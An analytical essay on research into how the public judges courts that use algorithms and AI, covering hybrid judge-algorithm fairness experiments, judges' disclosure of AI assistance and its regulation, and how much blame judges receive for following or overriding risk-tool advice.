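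These findings are compatible. Someone who expects little from human judges loses less when a machine replaces them, so the gap starts out smaller. If that person also suspects that the algorithm is biased, a judge who consults it will still seem less fair than one who doesn't. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach mention an experiment on traffic enforcement that fits the first point. Black participants preferred automated red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested Black citizens were underrepresented in the city's police force.

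The result for Black liberals is less certain than the overall one. The group is much smaller than the full sample, and the account of the racial difference changed between versions of the research. The result still deserves a follow-up, because Wisconsin requires COMPAS scores to come with warnings that such tools may rate minority offenders as high risk too often. A hybrid procedure that satisfies most of the public may be least convincing to people with particular reason to worry about the tool.

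### Why one experiment found a loss

If a judge who reviews a recommendation seems as fair as a judge without one, it is odd that Fine and colleagues found a small loss for the judge who combined expertise with an AI tool. To compare the studies, it helps to ask what share of the gap the hybrid procedure closes:

*share closed* = (*hybrid* − *machine*) / (*human* − *machine*)

A share of 0 percent means people rate the hybrid like the machine, and 100 percent means they rate it like the human. Fine and colleagues did not test a machine deciding alone, so the comparison uses the judge who relied fully on the tool instead. The shares in the first, second and fourth rows come from the published averages.

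| Experiment | What the human does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Always does a separate analysis | About 220 percent |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Sometimes does a separate analysis | About 80 percent |
| Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues | Reviews the recommendation, thoroughly or briefly | All of it |
| Fine and colleagues | Uses both expertise and an AI tool | 44 to 72 percent, depending on the measure |

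In every row, adding human judgment to a machine's helps. The studies differ only on whether it helps enough to match a human deciding alone.

Chance probably does not explain the disagreement. The loss of about 0.2 standard deviations that Fine and colleagues found was statistically significant, and Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues would very probably have detected a loss that large. If they divided their 7,651 participants evenly among the five kinds of court, each kind had about 1,500, and the standard error of a difference between two kinds was about 0.04 standard deviations, a fifth of that loss.

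The differences between the scales make the puzzle harder to solve. Fine and colleagues' procedural justice score is mostly about judges in general, so it should understate any loss, and their word-choice measure did show a loss about twice as large. The other two studies had people rate the fairness of the particular procedure, so if the mixed judge seemed less fair, their ratings should have shown this more clearly.

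The samples might account for some of the shortfall. A third of Fine and colleagues' participants were Black, and the hybrid procedure works less well for Black liberals. At worst, it would close the whole gap for everyone else and none of it for Black participants. If the gap is equally large in every group, the procedure would then close two-thirds of it overall, which is close to what Fine and colleagues found on two of their three measures. But the shortfall among Black participants must be smaller than that, since not all of them are liberals and the procedure did close part of the gap for those who are. Race alone therefore cannot explain the overall shortfall unless Hispanic participants, another third of the sample, also reacted differently.

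Differences in wording seem a more promising explanation. Fine and colleagues' comparison judge relied fully on personal expertise, which sounds almost like praise. A judge who uses "both" may sound like someone who has replaced part of that expertise with software. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's high-involvement scenario, the human does everything the comparison human does and also has the computer's prediction. That comparison human also carried out an in-depth analysis, yet the combination did better.

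Another difference is that the judge clearly has the final say in the hybrid courts of 2026, where the algorithm recommends and the judge then reviews and decides. Fine and colleagues left this open for their mixed judge, so some readers may have imagined that the judge let the tool's judgment replace the judge's own.

A judge who relied fully on the tool scored about 0.4 standard deviations below the expert judge on both scales, despite issuing the ruling and having the power to reject the advice. That loss is at least as large as the 0.24 to 0.33 that Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found for an algorithm with no judge at all. The scales are too different for an exact comparison, but a judge's legal authority does not seem to earn much trust if the judge never uses it. People may accept a brief review because the judge has at least done some checking.

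This is the most likely reconciliation, though nobody has tested it directly. It predicts that the loss Fine and colleagues found would shrink if their mixed story included a sentence in which the judge reviews the tool's output and then makes the final decision. If the loss stayed the same, the more likely cause would be the praise for expertise in the comparison story or the word "AI" itself.

### A reviewer who checks nothing

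Courts that want to use algorithms benefit from the public's trust in brief reviews, but that trust is a problem for anyone who expects judges to catch the algorithms' mistakes. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues use the term human-washing for the risk that nominal oversight will make a flawed process look legitimate. A careful review takes time, and judges have many cases. If the public rates a brief review as highly as a careful one, courts have no reason to make time for careful reviews on account of public opinion. A court can then adopt a bad tool, add a judge who approves whatever it recommends, and keep most people's confidence.

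Research on procedural justice has found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, which is why Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia care about fairness ratings. For the same reason, a defendant who is reassured by a human judge could accept a decision that deserved an appeal. If a tool is wrong more often for one group than for another, that reassurance would help the errors go unchallenged.

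The objection has force only if people's ratings ignore the quality of the review, and few experiments can show this. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach varied whether the human always or only sometimes did a separate analysis, and the experiments of 2026 compared thorough with brief reviews. Other studies, including Fine and colleagues', mention a human but don't vary how carefully that person checks. Bentsen and Johannesson's *Would People Reject AI Judgments as Being Procedurally Unfair?* describes an experiment with a representative sample of Norwegians that compares AI as support for judges with AI as their replacement. It also varies how explainable the system is, but not how closely the judge reviews it.

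The two studies that varied the intensity of the human's review found different effects. In the courtroom experiments, it made little difference to how fair the hybrid seemed, but Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated high involvement 0.36 points above low involvement. This may be because the low-involvement human in that study often did no analysis at all, while even a brief review implies that the judge looked at every case. People may also trust a judge, but not an immigration officer, to see quickly whether something is wrong.

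The participants were also not necessarily fooled. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's low-involvement story stated openly that the decision would usually rest on the computer alone, and people still rated it about as fair as a human's decision. They may have made a considered choice to accept a fast procedure that they expected to be accurate. Human-washing in the full sense requires the public to believe in a check that isn't happening, and a real court is unlikely to announce that its judges mostly just approve what the computer recommends.

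Effort is also only a rough measure of quality. A judge can study a risk score for an hour and still approve a wrong one, particularly when the formula is secret, as it is with COMPAS. People who prefer a thorough review are rewarding the appearance of care, which may not come with fewer mistakes.

Lawmakers have also relied on human reviewers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point to the principle in the European Union's data protection law that nobody should be subject to a decision based on fully automated processing, and to a provision in the then-proposed AI Act requiring high-risk systems to be designed so that humans can oversee them effectively. A judge who signs without reading might formally satisfy the first rule but not the second. The Wisconsin court's approach in *Loomis* is harder to satisfy with a signature, because the judge must name other factors that independently support the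 sentence, though the judge can still come up with those factors after seeing the score.

Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, doubts that even diligent judges can oversee high-risk decision-support systems as the AI Act expects. Banks examines judges' professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, concludes that the task is too big for judges alone, and proposes another way of involving them. On that view, a court that made its judges spend longer on each recommendation would still need someone else to check whether the tool was sound.

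## What happens when a judge discloses AI assistance

In the experiments described so far, researchers told participants whether the judge had used software. Outside experiments, people often aren't told. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, considers the objection that courts already use AI without a measurable loss of public trust. Avery replies that courts are at an early stage, and that many of these uses are gradual and out of public view.

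People can learn about AI assistance in several ways. A judge can inform the parties to a case by mentioning it in the ruling. A court can publish a policy that its judges may use AI, but the public can't learn from the policy whether a particular judge did. Or the judge can say nothing, and a lawyer or reporter may find out later. The same use of AI could affect a judge's standing differently in each situation.

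### What judges use and what they reveal

In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a survey to 502 federal judges, chosen at random from 1,738, and 112 answered. More than 60 percent of them had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so daily or weekly. With 112 answers, chance alone could move the first figure by about nine points either way, and judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply. A later question asked what they used AI for:

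| Use | Judges (of 110) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 17 | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 3 | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 2 | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |

Few federal judges say they let AI write any part of a ruling. Most of the AI use they could disclose is legal research, and their staff use AI for it more than they do. Others in their chambers used AI for legal research, according to 39.8 percent of judges.

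Judges may also not know they have anything to disclose. Fifteen judges who had reported using particular AI tools said, two questions later, that they did not use AI in their work. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges overlooked something or use the tools too rarely to count it. One judge asked whether text prediction counts as AI. Another does not use AI but receives research findings from a spouse who does. Several were unsure whether their staff used it. A disclosure rule would rely on these judges to recognize AI assistance when they receive it.

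A few judges have been very open about using AI. Kevin Newsom, who sits on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, wrote a concurrence in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) describing how he had asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means. The case was about whether insurance for landscaping work covered installing an in-ground trampoline. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a case about a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier, he did the same with the phrase "physically restrained," asking three chatbots ten times each to see how much the answers varied. He reproduced the answers so readers could check his interpretation of them.

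In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned an animal cruelty conviction over a dog left in a parked car on a hot day. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented and reported that he had asked ChatGPT whether such treatment harms a dog. He took the answer, yes, as a sign of common knowledge. Judge John Howard wrote a concurrence about the promise and risks of such tools in courts.

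None of these passages decided a case, since concurrences and dissents do not bind the parties. The judges also presented the chatbot's answer as evidence for an argument, much as they might cite a dictionary. Admitting that software drafted the reasons for a binding ruling goes further. The English appeal judge Colin Birss came closer to that in 2023, when he described asking ChatGPT to summarize an area of law. "It did it for me and I put it in my judgment," he said, according to Avery. He added that he already knew the answer, so he was well placed to notice a mistake.

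In two American cases in 2025, errors in rulings led to the discovery of AI use that the judges had not disclosed. Federal judges Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew the rulings after lawyers pointed out errors such as quotations that did not exist. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, both explained that someone on their staff had used a chatbot. Anyone who thought less of these judges afterward could have been reacting to the AI, the errors, or the delay before the explanation.

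### What the rules require

California's Rule 10.430, which the state's Judicial Council adopted in July 2025, is among the more detailed American rules on generative AI in courts. A court that allows its judges or staff to use generative AI must adopt a policy. The policy must cover staff use for any purpose, but judges' use only for tasks outside their adjudicative role. It must require disclosure when the final version of a written, visual or audio work given to the public consists entirely of AI output. The disclosure is a label, watermark or statement that describes how the court used AI and names the system.

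The rule requires disclosure only when public content consists entirely of AI output, which excludes most realistic cases. If a research attorney has a chatbot draft a ruling and then rewrites one paragraph, the rule no longer applies. Nor does it cover AI research or an AI summary of the evidence, since neither goes to the public. The rule also does not govern judges deciding cases. A separate California standard advises them to consider whether to disclose generative AI when they use it to create public content, so a judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has followed the standard.

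The guidance for judges in England and Wales calls for even less disclosure. Judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name, but they generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. This treats software like any other help a judge receives in private.

These rules may not cover some of the ways judges may want to use AI. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on 2025 focus groups with 12 British judges, including five UK Supreme Court justices. One judge complained that three-quarters of an English judgment consists of facts, statutes and the parties' arguments, and wanted AI to write that part and leave the decision to the judge. California's rule would not require disclosure of AI use in such a ruling, even if staff produced the AI text, because a person would have written a quarter of it.

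A court-wide policy gives the public little information about any particular case, because every defendant in a court that permits AI learns only that the judge may have used it.

The public learns even less from the policies of individual chambers. In Jaitley and colleagues' survey, a third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI, 20.4 percent formally prohibited it, and 24.1 percent had no official policy. Two defendants in the same courthouse could appear before judges with opposite policies without knowing it.

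### One ruling, three ways of producing it

To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to show people the same ruling with and without a statement by the judge about AI. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest is in Avery's earlier article, *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (2025).

Participants read about a court that interprets a law on the use of a public park. In one version, the court relies only on its own deliberation. In another, it uses AI to research the legal issues. In the third, an AI system does the research and the drafting, and the court only approves the result. The text of the ruling is the same in all three.

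Avery asked mainly about the law's halo, Avery's term for the sense that a legal ruling has moral force of its own, rather than about fairness. The halo has three parts: whether people feel they ought to defer to the ruling, whether it influences their own moral beliefs, and whether it tells them what others find acceptable. People rated the AI-drafted ruling significantly lower on all three. AI research alone also lowered the ratings, but by less. A parallel experiment on legislation produced the same order, with the highest ratings for statutes drafted without AI.

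Because the wording never changed, the difference must come from what readers learned about how the court produced it. The experiment doesn't fully support Avery's conclusion that people treat human authorship as part of what makes law legitimate, because in the AI-drafted version the court both uses AI and merely approves the result. Readers may have objected to the mere approval, and might have been just as unhappy if a clerk had written the draft.

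The research-only version has a similar problem, because it compares AI research with no help rather than with help from a person. The Kenyan experiment in *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* compared research by a program with research by a person and found no difference in legitimacy.

Participants also learned about the AI differently than they would from a real disclosure. An anonymous narrator told them, so they had no reason to think the judge was being either honest or evasive. The comparison group was told explicitly that the court had used no AI. In real life, the alternative to disclosure is a ruling that doesn't mention AI, and some readers will wonder whether the judge used it.

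### The cost of telling people

Research on other occupations has tested disclosure directly. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, using stories about professors, supervisors, subordinates, analysts, creative workers and investment funds. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not.

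According to the University of Arizona, where Schilke and Reimann work, trust fell by 16 percent for a professor who used AI in grading, 18 percent for companies that used it in advertising and 20 percent for graphic designers. In Fine and colleagues' study, the judge who combined expertise with AI scored 2 to 3 percent below the judge who used expertise alone, and the judge who relied fully on AI scored 5 to 7 percent below. But the scales in that study mostly concern judges in general, while Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in the person who used AI, so the smaller drop is weak evidence that judges lose less trust than professors.

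Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a lack of perceived legitimacy, and three of the experiments test this explanation. They call an action legitimate if it fits what people consider proper for someone in that role, which is different from a judge's right to decide and be obeyed. For example, students may expect a professor to read their essays, so a professor who admits to using AI seems to have broken an unwritten rule. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) also attributes the loss of trust to concerns about legitimacy.

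In other experiments in the series, the loss remained when the disclosure was reworded or made mandatory, and when participants already knew that AI was involved. It was smaller but still present among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate. It was also larger than a general dislike of algorithms would explain.

People lost more trust in someone whose AI use a third party exposed than in someone who disclosed it. But they still trusted those who disclosed it less than those who never mentioned AI.

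### What may carry over to judges

The effect is probably in the same direction for judges, since Avery found the same direction and people have strong expectations about how judges should work. The explanation is less certain to apply, because it depends on what those expectations are. Most people know that professors are supposed to grade essays, but fewer may know who researches a judge's cases or writes the first draft. Where the public has no firm idea of what is proper, a disclosure may not seem to break any rule.

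A judge publishes reasons that others can check, whereas the designer in a vignette can only show the finished design. Good reasons might make up for some of the loss from disclosure. Avery's result is a reason not to count on this, because readers in that experiment gave lower ratings to identical text. But they were reacting to a short description and had no personal stake that might have led them to study the reasoning.

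A losing party can also appeal, which may make AI assistance less alarming. It may equally make people suspicious, since someone who loses and learns that software helped write the ruling has a reason to hope a higher court will reverse it. Nobody has tested either possibility. Distrust also has different consequences in court, because a defendant cannot choose another judge the way a client can hire another designer. Courts risk people becoming less willing to accept rulings, which the experiments on disclosure have not measured.

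It is also unclear whether the loss will shrink as AI becomes common. Suppose *H* is the rating people give a judge they know to have worked without AI, *A* the rating they give a judge they know to have used it, and *p* the probability they assign to AI use when a ruling does not mention it. If they simply average over the two possibilities:

*rating after silence* = (1 − *p*) · *H* + *p* · *A*

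*loss from disclosing* = *rating after silence* − *A* = (1 − *p*) · (*H* − *A*)

Fine and colleagues found a loss of roughly 0.2 standard deviations on their two scales when a judge added AI to expertise. If *H* − *A* is that size and nobody suspects AI use, disclosure lowers the judge's rating by the full 0.2. If people assume that 60 percent of judges use AI, about the share in Jaitley and colleagues' survey, the drop is 0.08. On this model, disclosure has almost no effect once everyone assumes that judges use AI.

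Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that the model leaves something out, because disclosure lowered trust even when people knew about the AI. Perhaps a disclosure draws attention to something people would not otherwise have thought about, or sounds like an admission of guilt. If so, a judge would lose some trust by making the statement, whatever the public already assumes.

Exposure adds a different calculation. Let *D* be the loss from disclosing, *E* the larger loss from exposure, and *q* the probability that a silent judge is found out. Looking only at reputation, silence costs less on average if

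*q* · *E* < *D*, or *q* < *D* / *E*

If exposure harmed a judge twice as much as disclosure, the judge would do better to keep quiet whenever the chance of discovery was below one half. That chance is probably close to zero for a judge who used AI only to find cases and then read them. It is higher for a judge who pasted in a draft with invented citations, because opposing lawyers look up citations. The calculation therefore favors silence most for judges who used AI most carefully. The ratio of two is only an example, since nobody has measured *D* or *E* for judges.

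An experiment could settle much of this by comparing public reactions to rulings with no mention of AI, rulings with a statement by the judge, and rulings followed by a newspaper report that the judge had used AI without saying so. It would also need to vary the length of the statement. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, study the level of detail in disclosures about news writing, which matters at least as much in court. Readers can do much more with a disclosure like Newsom's, which reproduced the chatbot's answers, than with a line at the end of a ruling.

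### Whether parties need to know

The main argument for disclosing AI use in individual rulings is that someone who loses a case should have a fair chance to challenge mistakes in the ruling. Concealing the use of AI makes some mistakes harder to challenge, because AI can make mistakes that a reader of the ruling will not notice, and a party who does not know about the AI has no reason to look for them.

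The second premise has some support. One of the British judges in Solovey, Flanagan and Chen's focus groups had asked a chatbot about a familiar case. It found the right case but gave the opposite of the actual decision, in language taken from the judgment. This error is harder to catch than an invented citation, because someone who looked up the case would find a real one on the right subject and would have to read it to discover the mistake.

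Critics can answer that an appeal is about the ruling, not how the judge wrote it. If the ruling is legally wrong, the appeal court can correct it whether the mistake came from a chatbot, a clerk or a tired judge. Judges do not tell the parties which paragraphs a clerk drafted, and few lawyers think this makes an appeal unfair.

This reply works well for questions of law, which American appeal courts usually decide afresh. It works less well for findings of fact and sentences, where those courts defer to the trial judge and overturn only clear mistakes or abuses of discretion. They defer partly because the trial judge heard the witnesses and weighed the evidence. If the judge instead worked from a software summary of the testimony, there is less reason to defer, but neither the losing party nor the appeal court will know that the judge did so. Several judges in the focus groups made a similar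 distinction between trials and appeals. They were willing to let AI set out the facts on appeal, but not establish them at trial.

A useful disclosure would name the AI tool, explain what the judge used it for, and perhaps preserve the questions and answers. Wisconsin's warnings about COMPAS scores at least tell a defendant which tool was involved and what is wrong with it. Avery calls transparency one of the "easy" problems of AI in law, meaning that people can imagine solutions, such as logs and audits, even if these are expensive.

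### Whether disclosure punishes honest judges

Schilke and Reimann's findings support an argument against relying on voluntary disclosure. If people have less trust in those who disclose AI use, and judges who stay silent are seldom found out, then only candid judges lose standing for using it. Other judges will notice and keep quiet. The public may then associate AI with the few judges who admit to using it, who are quite possibly the careful ones.

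One answer is to require all judges to disclose AI use. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosure reduced trust even when it was mandatory, but a mandate would spread that loss across all the judges who use AI. The rule works only if judges comply, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether they have. Jaitley and colleagues' survey suggests that some judges would break the rule without realizing it, because they do not think of what they do as using AI or do not know whether their clerks use it.

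Another answer is that courts should disclose AI use and accept the loss. If people object to AI drafting once they know about it, then without disclosure they trust a court for work they wrongly believe a human did. Flórez Rojas (2025), in *Algocracy in the Judiciary*, argues that the legitimacy of law depends on both normative correctness and social acceptance that comes from trust. Disclosure can make a ruling easier to examine and perhaps to correct, but fewer people may accept it.

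How convincing this answer is depends on why people object. If they have considered how judges work and think judges should write their own reasons, courts have to respect the objection or argue against it. If they are reacting to the word "AI" and would be equally troubled to learn how much clerks write, a disclosure that mentions only software gives them a distorted picture. The experiments cannot yet distinguish these two kinds of objection.

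### Whether a ruling needs a human author

Some critics think no disclosure could make an AI-written ruling acceptable. The law professor Joshua Davis, whose argument Avery sets out, holds that anyone who imposes a legal judgment on others must be able not only to produce reasons for it but also to weigh them, be persuaded by counterarguments and take responsibility. He argues that this requires a first-person point of view, which present AI systems do not have. On this view, an AI's ruling lacks the authority of a judgment even if every word matches what a judge would have written.

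Legal positivists, who hold that a rule is law because of how officials made it, can reject the conclusion. If the proper judge signs the ruling under the proper procedure, it is valid no matter who composed it. Avery replies that this shows the ruling is valid, but not that the people it governs will regard it as legitimate. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who doubt that human consciousness is what it seems, raise a different challenge, because on their view judges differ less sharply from machines. Avery answers that, whatever consciousness turns out to be, people treat reasons as their own and accept blame for them, and AI systems so far do not.

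A more practical reply to Davis is that a judge can own reasons that someone else wrote. Judges who sign a clerk's draft take responsibility for it and can be criticized and reversed for it. If ownership comes from reading a text, agreeing with it and answering for it, then a judge can own a chatbot's draft in the same way. Davis's argument would still apply to a ruling that a machine issued alone or that a judge signed without reading, but not to one that a judge checked line by line.

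Defenders of human authorship can respond that writing is part of deciding, as some of the judges in the focus groups thought. One described working out the result "in a human way" as a critical part of writing a judgment, and doubted that a system based on prediction does the same. Some people discover that an argument fails only when they try to write it down, and a judge who starts from a finished draft may never discover this. The same objection applies to drafts written by clerks. Justices of the UK Supreme Court usually write their own judgments and leave research to their assistants, but judges in busier courts have less time to write and may find this harder to do.

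Some legal scholars expect AI to make opinions easier to produce, livelier and less deliberative, and the public to become more cynical about persuasive rulings. Some courts may then ban AI writing tools to preserve the authority of human authorship. But readers would have to take a court's word that its judges write without AI, with no better way to check than they have now.

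## Blame when the judge follows or overrides the advice

Most of the studies described so far asked people about a procedure without telling them whether the decision had been a mistake. Suppose instead that a judge releases a defendant who then hurts someone, and the court file shows what the software recommended. The judge seems to have an excuse if the software recommended release, but critics can cite the recommendation against the judge if it was jail.

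### The safer route

In a 2021 chapter on the ethics of AI in law, the legal scholar Harry Surden imagines a judge releasing a defendant who has a high risk score and then commits a crime. Critics can point to a seemingly precise number that the judge chose to override. Surden thinks adopting the recommendation is safer for the judge, since "she can always point to the numerical risk score as a justification."

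This gives judges a reason to follow advice they believe is wrong. Surden also objects that a score can look more precise than it is, and that responsibility shifts from the judge to the software and from the public sector to the private companies that build the tools. Similar pressure may exist outside the courts. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI system that rated a student as potentially suicidal, because he might be held liable.

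The prediction contains two claims, which are easier to test separately. Let *B* be the average blame that people assign to a judge after the same bad outcome:

*blame cover* = *B*(alone) − *B*(follow)

*exposure* = *B*(override) − *B*(alone)

Surden's argument implies that a judge who follows the advice should receive less blame than one who decides alone, and a judge who overrides it should receive more. The path model of blame supports the same predictions.

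There are also reasons to doubt that following an algorithm reduces the blame a judge receives. Ozer and colleagues note that the public tends to think of AI in human terms, so people may treat an algorithm like any other expert, and trust in experts has been falling. In earlier studies, most people who received an algorithm's advice gave more weight to their own estimate. People who are reluctant to hand over their own judgment may not excuse a judge who does.

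### A drunk driver on probation

Ozer and colleagues tested the prediction using a story they developed with a law enforcement professional who had spent more than 20 years evaluating defendants for judges. In the story, a judge sentencing a repeat drunk driver grants him probation. The man drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian.

Each respondent read one of seven versions. In one, the judge decides without advice. In the other six, the judge hears from "a computer algorithm designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts," from an experienced probation officer, or from both. The advice is either probation, which the judge follows, or imprisonment, which the judge overrides. The judge's decision and the pedestrian's death are the same in all seven, so only the advice can explain a difference in blame.

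The first study pooled two samples that matched the American population demographically. One consisted of the 923 respondents (62 percent) who passed attention checks in an online sample of 1,500 in June 2021. The other consisted of 1,842 respondents from a panel run by the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal"), and the researchers rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1.

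Blame rose in both cases. It was about 0.09 higher for a judge who followed the algorithm than for a judge who decided alone, and about 0.06 higher for a judge who overrode it. The original scale covers nine points from bottom to top, so the changes in points are:

Following: 0.09 × (10 − 1) = 0.81

Overriding: 0.06 × (10 − 1) = 0.54

Judges who follow the algorithm's recommendation therefore get almost a point more blame than judges who have no recommendation, so the advice doesn't shield them. Overriding the recommendation also increases blame, as Surden's argument implies, but by no more than following it does.

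These effects are small compared with how much people disagreed. Ozer and colleagues report values of *d* between 0.16 and 0.28 for the six kinds of advice, the largest being for the judge who followed the algorithm. Dividing the 0.09 difference by 0.28 gives a standard deviation of about 0.32, or nearly three points on the original scale. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the judge following the algorithm would assign more blame about 58 times in 100. The advice had no effect on whether people said they would vote for the judge in an election.

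Whether the algorithm had recommended probation or prison made no reliable difference. Blame for overriding was 0.03 lower than blame for following, which was not a significant difference. With roughly 350 to 400 readers per version, chance could move that gap by about 0.05 either way, so following could still reduce blame by at most about 0.02, or 0.2 points out of 10. An effect that small should not worry a judge much.

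The source of the advice made no significant difference either. A probation officer's recommendation raised blame about as much as the algorithm's did. Advice from both also raised blame, although Ozer and colleagues had predicted that agreement between the two would protect the judge best. A judge who followed both got 0.053 more blame than a judge who decided alone, the smallest increase of the six. Readers blamed the algorithm for recommending probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

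Fine and colleagues' results and the Kenyan clerk experiment would fit together if people think a little less of any judge who relies on someone else's analysis. Ozer and colleagues found that pattern when they compared a judge alone, a judge with a human adviser and a judge with software. But they measured blame after a death, and people may react differently when they rate the legitimacy of a judge who has made no visible mistake.

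Other evidence suggests that people treat recommendations from a judge and an AI alike even when they receive them themselves. In the second of two experiments in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, participants gave their own view of a case in which a judge or an AI had recommended prison. Their answers depended on whether there were mitigating circumstances, not on who made the recommendation. The experiment measured deference to advice, so it does not show how people would treat a judge who accepted the same recommendation.

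The comparison with the judge who decided alone is weaker because, as Ozer and colleagues acknowledge, that judge's story also differed in other ways from the versions with advice. A story in which the judge weighs a recommendation gives readers more to think about than one that says only that the judge granted probation, and the extra detail might itself make the decision seem more deliberate and more open to criticism. The comparison between following and overriding is safer because those two stories have nearly the same form.

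### A second study, with a smaller effect

Ozer and colleagues repeated the experiment in March 2022 with three versions, in which the judge decides alone, follows the algorithm or overrides it. Of 3,656 people who took part, 1,423 passed the attention check. Blame was again higher in both versions with an algorithm than when the judge decided alone, but the increases were smaller than in the first study and neither was statistically significant. Blame again did not differ significantly between following and overriding.

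Ozer and colleagues say this is not surprising, because small effects often fail to replicate. That explanation is fair for overriding but less convincing for following, where the first study found a *d* of 0.28. If the 1,423 respondents were divided evenly, each version had about 474 readers, enough to detect a true effect of 0.28 about 99 times in 100. The penalty for following was probably smaller than the first study suggested.

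However, neither study found any sign that following an algorithm protects a judge from blame. Ozer and colleagues also estimated the chance of a significant result in the opposite direction at about 1 percent for each version. That estimate depends on an assumed size for the true effect, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The simpler evidence is that the results from three samples, with more than 4,000 respondents in total, all leaned against such protection.

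### Readers who trust experts

An average close to zero can mean that nobody cares about the advice, or that some people blame the judge more because of it while others blame the judge less. Ozer and colleagues suspected the second explanation. Before running the second study, they predicted that people who trust experts would be harsher on a judge who overrides the algorithm and more forgiving of one who follows it. They measured this trust by asking respondents how much they distrusted seven types of experts.

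They then estimated how blame changes with trust within each version of the story. In simplified form:

*Blame* = *α* + *γ* · *Trust* + error

The difference between the *γ* for overriding and the *γ* for deciding alone shows how much trust in experts changes the reaction to an override. When the judge decided alone, *γ* was almost zero, so trust in experts made almost no difference to blame. When the judge overrode the algorithm, *γ* was clearly positive, and people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33 percent more than those with the least. When the judge followed the algorithm, the most trusting blamed the judge about 17 percent less, but this relationship could not be distinguished from chance.

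A made-up example shows how this can produce an average of zero. Suppose the 33 percent is a share of the blame scale, and a reader in the middle of the trust scale blames the overriding judge exactly as much as the judge who decided alone. The most trusting reader would then assign about 1.5 points out of 10 more blame for overriding, and the least trusting would assign about 1.5 points less. If trust were spread evenly, these differences would cancel out, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that overriding makes no difference, although it changes how much blame nearly every reader assigns.

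In the real data, the overriding judge got more blame than the judge who decided alone only among readers with the highest trust in experts, a minority of the sample. Most respondents apparently thought a judge could reasonably reject the algorithm's advice, even though they knew the advice had been right. Surden's prediction about overriding may therefore hold for only one part of the public. Someone who trusts experts thinks the judge should have heeded the warning, while someone who distrusts them thinks the judge used common sense and was unlucky.

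This finding is more tentative than the lack of an average effect. The researchers randomly assigned the judge's behavior but not the readers' trust in experts, and readers who differ in trust also differ in education, politics and outlook. The reported pattern is also hard to reconcile with the average. If most readers blamed the overriding judge less than the judge who decided alone, average blame would probably be lower for the overriding judge, but it was slightly higher. A few very trusting readers could have raised the average, or the straight line may describe the relationship poorly.

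Politics doesn't explain blame in any simple way. In the first study, respondents who identified more strongly with the Republican Party reacted to the algorithm by blaming the judge more, whether the judge followed or overrode it. Distrust of experts should have made them blame the judge more for following it and less for overriding it. Trust in algorithms came closer to the predicted pattern. It seemed to reduce blame for following the advice, though the confidence interval just includes zero (estimate −0.11, interval −0.23 to 0.004). Age, gender, race and education made no difference.

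### Blaming a judge for letting the tool decide

In their second study, Ozer and colleagues tested two explanations for why following an algorithm would add to blame if it is a respectable source of advice. One was that advice raises expectations, because people might think a judge with a sophisticated tool ought to get the answer right. Respondents who expected more accuracy did blame the judge more, but reading that the judge had followed the algorithm did not raise respondents' expectations, so higher expectations cannot explain the added blame.

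The other explanation was abdication, the perception that the judge let the tool's judgment replace the judge's own. Two questions measured this by asking how far the decision reflected the judge's evaluation or the adviser's, and whose evaluation it should have reflected. Respondents who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and those who said so blamed the judge more. They made similar points in their comments, and one noted that judges "hold the office."

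Ozer and colleagues used mediation analysis, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did for beliefs about accuracy, to estimate how much of the effect of following on blame passes through the belief that the judge should have done more of the thinking. They multiplied the amount by which following strengthens this belief by the extra blame that comes with each one-step increase in it. The product was 0.017 on the scale from 0 to 1 (confidence interval 0.007 to 0.030), which they report as about 66 percent of the effect of following.

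The 66 percent is a share of a very small total effect. If the indirect effect of 0.017 is 66 percent of the total, the total is about 0.026, or 0.23 points on the scale from 1 to 10, and the part that passes through abdication is 0.15 points. The total was not statistically significant and may be near zero, which makes the percentage unstable. With the same indirect effect, a true total of 0.05 would give a share of 34 percent.

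As in the earlier mediation analyses, nobody randomly assigned the belief, so it could be linked with blame without causing it. A reader angry about the pedestrian's death may blame the judge first and then agree that the judge should have thought harder, as Alicke's theory would predict. Someone who dislikes computers in court might give both answers for that reason alone.

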